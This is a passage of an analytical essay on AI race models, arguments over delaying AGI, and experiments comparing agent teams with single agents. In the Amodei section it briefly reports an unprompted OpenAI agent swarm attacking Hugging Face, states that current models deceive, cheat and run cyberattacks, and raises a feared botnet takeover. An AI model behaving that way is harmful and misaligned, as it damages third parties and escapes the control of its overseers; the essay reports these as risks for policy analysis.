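But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth $(1-p)vB/W$ per round. In the paper, developers imitate whoever does well. Safe development then has the advantage only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

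$$\frac{B}{2W} + 0 > \frac{(1-p)vB}{W} + \frac{(1-p)vB}{2W}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Between 33% and 78%, they would all benefit if everyone developed safely, but they don't do so. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps in this range. They find that it does harm below 33% because it slows everyone down. This last conclusion needs care because the thresholds count only the developers' own gains and losses. Although an ambitious company may reasonably accept a 30% risk of bankruptcy, it shouldn't accept the same risk of killing other people.

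Making safe methods almost as fast as unsafe ones doesn't help much here. If unsafe developers are only 1% faster, the dilemma zone is wider than before, running from about 1% to 67%, because a slightly faster developer still wins the whole prize. A safe method removes the dilemma only if it is at least as fast as the unsafe one. When AGI is far off, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe developers do much better.

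Researchers have also had players act out races of this kind. In the game used by *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize, but a company's unsafe moves raise the chance that it loses everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on what their opponent did, their position in the race and how the first round went. The paper cautions that these findings came from exploratory analysis and that the risk in the game was private, so unsafe moves could not ruin a rival or the public. The results give some evidence of how players respond to a tradeoff between speed and safety, but they don't test whether that tradeoff exists, because the experimenters wrote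 it into the rules.

### When cheaper safety pays for more performance

A developer that finds a cheaper way to be safe doesn't have to spend the saving on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. The amounts of performance $p$ and safety $s$ are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

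Here $s$ is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so $s = 9$ means nine to one, or 90%. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the spending is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly its returns diminish. The exponent $\theta$ sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. It can be zero or negative, for example if customers only buy self-driving cars that are safe, but a substantial tradeoff is more likely, according to the paper.

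Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and developers buy more for both purposes. Doubling both amounts multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$, which lowers them if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the factor is 1.19 if $\theta = 0.5$ and 0.84 if $\theta = 1.5$. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing lowers safety under the same condition when identical developers choose their spending strategically. They checked this by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove it.

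They don't report what happens when safety becomes cheaper, but it follows from their equations. Take two identical developers with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, each with nine-to-one odds of avoiding disaster, who lose nothing in a disaster beyond the prize and their spending. If $A$ rises by 10%, the odds improve by only about 6%, because both developers spend about 4% less on safety and 3% more on performance. They are safer than before, but they use part of the improvement to race faster. This happens because each extra precaution is worth less to a developer that is already fairly safe, while beating the rival is worth more when the prize is more likely to survive.

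Giving one developer a large enough discount on computing can raise safety to any desired level, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. A large lead has a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. The result no longer strictly holds if developers want to beat each other but also want advanced AI sooner for its own sake.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

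One might expect developers to slow down if the disaster would be bad enough for all of them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. In his model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe, and the prize $V$ goes to the leader apart from a share $S$ for the rival. With probability $1-\pi$, both suffer a disaster of cost $C$. Their payoffs are

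$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)C - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)C.$$

A developer would rather lead than follow when $L > F$. The disaster term, $(1-\pi)C$, appears in both $L$ and $F$ and cancels, so the condition becomes $V > I/((1-2S)\pi)$. But leading has a positive payoff only when $V > (I + (1-\pi)C)/((1-S)\pi)$.

If the rival gets no share of the prize, $I = 1$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $C = 10$, developers deploy once the prize exceeds 2, although they should expect a loss until it exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of disaster raises the upper threshold to 22 without changing the lower one. Guaranteeing the rival about 45% of the prize would eliminate the region in this example.

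The size of the disaster cancels out only if somebody deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster, in both of the situations being compared. It matters again if a developer thinks that holding back might persuade its rival to hold back too. Tan's result therefore fits the final stage of a race that nobody can stop better than it fits the years before.

In his model, a developer also has more reason to deploy first if it believes its own design is safer. Suppose it thinks its AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 50%. With the same costs as before and no share of the prize for the loser, the value of keeping the rival from deploying cancels the entire cost of going first, so the developer will deploy for any prize above zero. If two developers each believed this about themselves, both would hurry to deploy.

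In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let developers respond to each other. Two firms can change speed at any time, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and public institutions, rises at its own fixed rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and more likely the further above it the firm is. If the firms pause, the existing system stays risky until the threshold catches up.

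Suppose racing together would make each firm's profits grow by 10% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the firms kept pace with safety, their profits would grow by 5% a year. Starting from the threshold, firms deciding jointly would prefer this to racing forever if racing exposed them to an effective hazard of more than 5% a year. If they decide separately, their choices also depend on whether one of them can profit by breaking away. At low hazard, the firms race. At high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

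Faster progress on safety makes pacing more likely, but firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can keep new capabilities secret for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found secrecy helpful. The results differ because teams in their model choose only once, so knowledge of a rival only helps a team decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond over time can use the same knowledge to make their restraint depend on what the rival does.

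*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may wait too long to deploy because they want to learn from a rival's experiments, but that a first-mover advantage causes premature deployment, especially when the firms' technologies are similar.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk that AGI is disastrous when it comes. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. A network that let each firm do more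 with the same computers would presumably act like extra resources, so its effect on safety would also depend on the number of firms.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, dated November 2026, quantifies the race in the most detail. It covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. They share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize.

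In the model, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, reach AGI in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, that share would fall to 0.06%, reaching AGI would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

The paper explains the gap by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, labs accept another month if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to offset the losses from waiting. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger from its own speed, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points, and its fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5. In the main version of the model, adding labs raises the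 chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four.

Restraint by a single lab has a limited effect. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose the assumed speed, so neither figure should be read as a prediction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so coordination reduces the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The 69 months also depend on the assumption that little is lost by delay. The labs' payoff leaves out their income from customers and the public's gain from having advanced AI sooner. If the common rule may delay arrival by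 at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

The paper also models how developers respond to better safety methods. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements the paper tests, racing faster cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Better safety methods therefore still make this race safer, but only by about two-thirds to three-quarters as much as they would if the labs kept their pace.

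Openness has a stronger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This is encouraging for people who want to build AGI as an open network, but the result depends on publication being complete and immediate. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and either practice partly restores the race.

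### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

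*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety. To test how much, the paper raises every lab's safety share from 5% of computing power to 25%, far more than the accord requires. The labs then shift computing power from customers to research, raising the research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be about 4%. Even if the four layers became law, each lab would still choose its own speed.

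The paper is right that nothing in the accord restricts speed directly. But it represents an audit only as extra or more productive safety work. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a board to postpone a release, which would slow that lab down, and the model can't include this. The model also doesn't measure how well the audits would work. The accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results, so it may do little to create the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh think would help firms pace themselves.

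### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse, whatever the developers' incentives. They call this "structural rather than accidental". Open-ended systems keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from. A network of agents that kept inventing and absorbing new members might well qualify.

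Their reasoning starts from the definition of novelty, which says that an open-ended system will always produce something later that is harder to predict for an observer who knows only what they know today. A safety check done today therefore can't be relied on to cover what comes later. Producing new things faster also gives people less time to understand them, and parts that are safe separately may be harmful together. They cite the agent platform OpenClaw as an example. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, its registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there.

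This is a serious reason to keep checking such systems while they run, but it doesn't establish a trilemma. A system can be hard to predict without being dangerous. For example, a program that invents mathematical proofs could become faster and more original without becoming less safe if a reliable checker rejected the invalid ones. The formal definitions don't include speed. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for alignment failing over time doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The OpenClaw figures describe one fast-growing platform, with no slower one for comparison.

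The paper also states the claim in a weaker and a stronger form. It says in a caption that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximized at once, which is plausible. But in the text it says that improving two necessarily degrades the third, which would be true only of a system already on the trade-off frontier. The paper's own suggestions, such as closed test environments and layered monitoring, would have little point if no system could become safer without becoming slower or less inventive.

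*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) described a tension between creativity and control, and left open whether people could control open-ended AI systems productively and predictably.

### Where the tradeoff comes from

In each of the race models, the tradeoff between speed and safety enters through an assumption that is easy to find:

| Model | What makes speed and safety conflict | What happens without it |
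|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A team's score is its capability minus its safety | The leader chooses full safety |
| Han and colleagues | Unsafe developers move faster | If safe developers are faster, they win the prize |
| Jensen and colleagues | Both draw on one budget, and performance can make safety harder | With a negative $\theta$, performance makes safety easier, though the budget still has to be divided |
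| Tan | A system becomes safer only through time spent waiting | Waiting no longer makes AGI safer |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Safety advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than capability can | If safety always kept up, racing would carry no risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources spent on speed are unavailable for safety | Firms would have nothing to divide |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Safety knowledge builds up month by month | Slowing down raises the risk, so no lab does it |

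These assumptions are mostly reasonable, but the models derive the consequences of a tradeoff and can't show that it exists or how large it is. Citing them against Kaplan would be circular, because he denies the tradeoff they assume. They don't support him either, because setting $k$ to zero in an equation doesn't show that anyone can build a system for which it is zero. Finding the real value of $k$ requires measurements on working AI systems.

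## Arguments over whether reaching AGI sooner or later is safer

Models of racing developers mostly concern how careful each developer will be. The date of AGI may also matter, even if every developer takes the same care, because the world could be much better prepared for it in 2035 than in 2028. It could also be worse prepared, and waiting would delay the benefits.

### The case for slowing down

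In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Reece (2026) quotes their reason, which is that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen security and oversight. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't ask for a stop or a pause. Somebody could therefore sign it while unsure whether a delay will be necessary.

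Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is already necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons. AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

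He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually a global arrangement.

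Amodei's other argument is that institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI models took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and four years is a short time for a legislature. But institutions may waste the extra time if they act only once the danger is obvious, and Amodei's view of 2023 suggests that researchers can waste it too.

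Amodei's proposals are modest compared with his warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Anthropic's first speed limit is a promise not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate us from dangerous capabilities. Even then, the waiting periods would add up to at most 12 weeks, far short of a year or two. Amodei describes the measure as an experiment and a first step.

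The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a much longer delay. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together, so each can take its time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. Less powerful AI would keep spreading through the economy during the delay. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that GDP could double every year even under the slowdown. If he is right, most of the economic benefit doesn't have to wait for superintelligence.

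### Overhangs and lost leads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve gradually. One of his reasons was that an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. More recently, Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want AGI to arrive soon and still want its later development to be slow.

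To see how an overhang works, suppose the computing power available for training a model triples every year, and governments ban large training runs for two years while chipmakers carry on. When the ban ends, developers can train with nine times as much computing power as before, skipping the successive models that would have appeared in between. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries that this jump would be riskier than steady progress because society would not have learned from the weaker systems. In an extreme case, the ban might last until a dangerous model could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

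But an overhang doesn't make AGI arrive earlier than it would have without the ban. Developers would have had nine times the computing power by then anyway, and they would have learned more from using it. The ban would give safety researchers two years with the existing models instead of two years with a series of better ones. Which is worth more depends on how much researchers can still learn from the existing models. The overhang would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the ban, or if the ban covered chip production. So the argument is stronger against stopping and restarting than against the steadily slower pace that Amodei proposes.

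Losing the lead by slowing down is a harder problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, which agrees with most of the race models. Advocates of a slowdown generally accept this and ask for an agreement. Amodei also wants restrictions on chip exports to China, so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty. It concedes that the treaty would give up the US lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information, but considers racing more dangerous.

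An agreement needs willing governments. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of jointly limiting research.

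Anyone who opposes a pause only because it would give up the lead should support one that binds everybody. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would support such a pause or explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. Amodei's position on this matters because a global pause would remove only the first of his three objections.

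### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even a perfectly enforced delay would deprive people of any benefits AGI would have brought in the meantime. The economist Charles Jones studies how much risk those benefits could justify. The figures below come from his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). A journal published a version of it in 2024.

In his first model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes people richer at rate $g$ and carries a risk $\delta$ of ending the world. After $T$ years, consumption per person has grown from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and humanity has survived with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. Another year is worthwhile as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in growth. Society should therefore stop when consumption reaches the level $c^*$ at which

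$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

Here $u(c)$ is the utility of consuming $c$, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is now about 6. As people get richer, $v$ rises because a year of life gives them more utility and an extra dollar gives them less.

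Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. The ratio $g/\delta$ is 10, so society should keep going until $v$ has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If marginal utility falls faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient $\gamma$ of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. Doubling the risk to 2% a year lowers the ratio to 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start. Jones invented the two risk figures to illustrate the model.

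In his second model, society gambles once, at the start. With $\gamma = 2$, it should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. This is because extra years of life can be compared directly with the years extinction would take away, while extra money is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty.

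On these numbers, wealth alone is a weak reason to hurry, and the case for speed depends mostly on medicine. Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

In the models, the risk doesn't fall while society waits, although Jones says that delay might be best if it did. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. A 2025 correction fixed an error in the code, and in the new version a pause is best for some parameter values.

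### Bostrom's calculation of when to launch

Bostrom's analysis focuses on longer lives. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people will also die if it isn't built. Instead, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

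He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Superintelligence could allow medicine to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

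The choice of date is more interesting. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at rate $r$ as safety work advances, so a launch after $t$ years fails with probability $p_0e^{-rt}$. The expected remaining years of life are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

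The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second counts the years they gain if they survive the wait and the launch succeeds. The best date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if that is negative.

If the initial risk is 50% and safety work halves it every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If safety work cuts the risk by only a tenth every year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth every year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die during a delay that barely reduced the risk. So in this model, pessimism about safety research can favour launching sooner.

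Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when they can test the actual system and use its help. He therefore often recommends getting to that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Amodei's remark about bacteria relies on the same idea, that time is more useful once researchers have the right systems to study. But Amodei thinks current models are already good enough to make a slowdown worthwhile, while Bostrom would save most of the delay until AGI-capable systems exist.

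The calculation counts only people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom apparently replied that he would not argue this is the correct moral view. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

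The model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of one in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period, whereas Bostrom's constant rate spreads them evenly. His conclusion that launching early is often better is much weaker without this simplification.

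### How much a year has to buy

Bostrom's formula can be rearranged to show what a delay must achieve. Let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe if AGI is launched now, and let $d$ be the amount by which a year's delay lowers it. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$d > m_0(1-p) - m_1.$$

The first term on the right is the share of people who would die during the year but would otherwise have survived the launch. The small second term is a credit for the year that everyone else lives in the meantime.

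Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of AGI against the other extinction risks that accumulate while the world waits. If only humanity's survival counts and those other risks total $h$ a year, the delay is worthwhile when $d > h(1-p)$.

For a 20% chance of catastrophe, the rules give very different answers:

| What the calculation counts | Reduction needed from a year's delay |
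|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive, on Bostrom's assumptions | 1.9 points |
| The same, but discounting future years at 3% a year | 1.3 points |
| The same discount, with life twice as good after AGI | 2.9 points |
| Bostrom's assumptions, but AGI extends remaining life only from 40 to 60 years | 0.3 points |
| Bostrom's assumptions, but today's actual death rate | 0.5 points |
| Only humanity's survival, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.08 points |

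Much of the disagreement comes from differing moral views and medical forecasts. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should accept a year's delay for less than a twentieth of the safety gain that Bostrom's basic model requires.

The rest of the disagreement is about the value of $d$. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of a 20% risk, $d$ is 2 points, and waiting passes the test in every row but one. If it removes a hundredth, $d$ is 0.2 points, and waiting passes only in the last row. Amodei's claim that a year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk suggests a large $d$, but he gives no figure, and nobody has measured it. If a delay created a dangerous overhang or handed the lead to a careless developer, $d$ might even be negative, and waiting would fail every test in the table.

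$d$ also depends on how the delay comes about. It may be several points for a year in which every developer slows down under inspection, but negative if the most careful company drops out of the race. $d$ is also likely to shrink as the easier safety problems are solved, so a good case for a one-year delay doesn't necessarily justify a ten-year one.

Whether Plan A's ten-year delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If the initial risk is 20%, Bostrom's formula gives an average of 1,120 more years of life for launching immediately. Waiting ten years gives 1,099 even if the wait removes the risk completely, so no amount of safety progress could justify it. At today's death rate, the same wait gives about 1,300 years, and it is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 14.5%. If AI also improves medicine during those ten years, as it might in the booming economy Kokotajlo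 pictures, waiting loses even fewer years of life. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach everyone.

### What a faster method would have to achieve

A method that hastened AGI would bring its benefits forward, but it would also give up the safety progress that people would have made in the extra time. Suppose that existing methods would produce AGI in three years with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that launching now with the same level of safety knowledge would carry a 20% chance. A network of agents could deliver AGI today, which is roughly the saving Kaplan promises. To be a net gain, it would need a chance of catastrophe below

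- 16% on Bostrom's assumptions
- 12% at today's actual death rate
- 10.3% if only humanity's survival counts, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year.

A network that was only as safe as other systems built today would fail all of these tests. To pass the last two, its design would have to make up for nearly all the progress safety researchers would otherwise have made in three years. That is possible, especially if the network also sped up safety research, but it is much harder than being safer than today's large models.

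These percentages have to cover the whole world, including everyone who copies the method. They also assume that the network's owner launches immediately. A developer that reached AGI three years early could spend part of that time testing it, which is close to what Bostrom recommends. But it could do so only while it stayed ahead, and Bostrom thinks the current leader is ahead by a few months. If competitors could copy the network within weeks, reaching AGI three years sooner would not give its inventor three years to make it safe.

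## Experiments comparing teams of agents with single agents

The first premise of Kaplan's argument was that a network of agents can do things its best member cannot do alone. A network can bring AGI forward only if this is true. Researchers can test the premise fairly cheaply by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team. The results depend heavily on the task and on how much computation the single agent is allowed to use.

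### The same models in five arrangements

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a large controlled comparison from Google Research, reported that teams of agents did much better than single agents on tasks whose parts can be done in parallel, and worse on tasks whose steps must be done in order. That version of the study covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement of agents and one benchmark. The researchers later extended it to 260 configurations, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks.

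The simplest arrangement used a single agent. In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work and checks what comes back) directed three others. Decentralised teams debated for three rounds and then looked for a consensus. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let the agents talk to one another. Every arrangement had the same tools.

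The table shows a single agent's success rate on each benchmark, averaged over the models, and how much the best and worst teams changed that rate.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
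| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |
| WorkBench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. If a single agent succeeds on 30% of tasks, a team with a gain of 80.8% succeeds on 54%, and a team with a loss of 70% succeeds on 9%. The average change across all the benchmarks and arrangements was a loss of 0.3%, so choosing a team regardless of the task would not have improved performance on average.

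### Why a team gains on one task and loses on another

Much of the difference can be explained from the logs. A single agent took three steps to make a diorite wall in Minecraft: looking up the recipe, putting six blocks of diorite in the grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent its effort on messages about the task.

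Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had gathered enough information. A team could assign one agent to regulatory news, one to the filings and one to the company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each depending on the one before, and a system can take 12 steps in total. A single agent can finish with two steps left. If three agents get four steps each and each uses one for messages, only nine steps of work remain, so the team can't finish. Each agent also has to describe the state of the work to the next one, and anything the description leaves out is lost. If the task is instead three separate questions, the agents need to communicate very little, and each can concentrate on one question.

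Larger teams pay more for coordination. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of turns $T$ that a team of $n$ agents takes,

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724},$$

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. Per agent, that is a rise from 8 turns to 16. They tested teams of up to nine. With the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, and with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro a decentralised team peaked earlier. Nobody should extend this curve to Kaplan's millions of agents, because a large network wouldn't have every agent talk to every other. But the experiment gives no sign that gains keep growing as members join.

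It also tested his idea that a network is always more intelligent than its best part. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, a small margin on 100 questions.

### How firm the 45% threshold is

The researchers conclude that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

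$$0.040 - 0.236\,P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when $P$ passes 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45%. There is a sensible reason to expect some such threshold, since an agent that already succeeds leaves its colleagues little to add and plenty to spoil.

The evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than the researchers suggest. They call the effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes their strictest test is a different one, which shows that teams tend to do well on the tasks where single agents also do well. The coefficient that produces the threshold has a p-value of 0.105 once the test allows for all the results coming from only six benchmarks, so chance could plausibly explain it. The results in the table also don't fit the threshold neatly. A team beat the single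 agent on WorkBench, where the single-agent score was highest, and even the best team gained little on two of the three benchmarks where single agents scored below 45%.

The formula as a whole fits modestly. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results that the researchers held back from the fitting. A much simpler formula, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together add very little. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a summary on the training site DAIR.AI Academy, gives an R² of 0.513 for the full formula in the earlier version with four benchmarks.

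The formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, wrongly choosing the hybrid team for all three. The best team improved GPT-5.2 only from 45% to 48%, or three more questions out of 100, but it raised Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Weaker agents therefore still gained more, although choosing the best of four teams after seeing the scores overstates the teams' gains.

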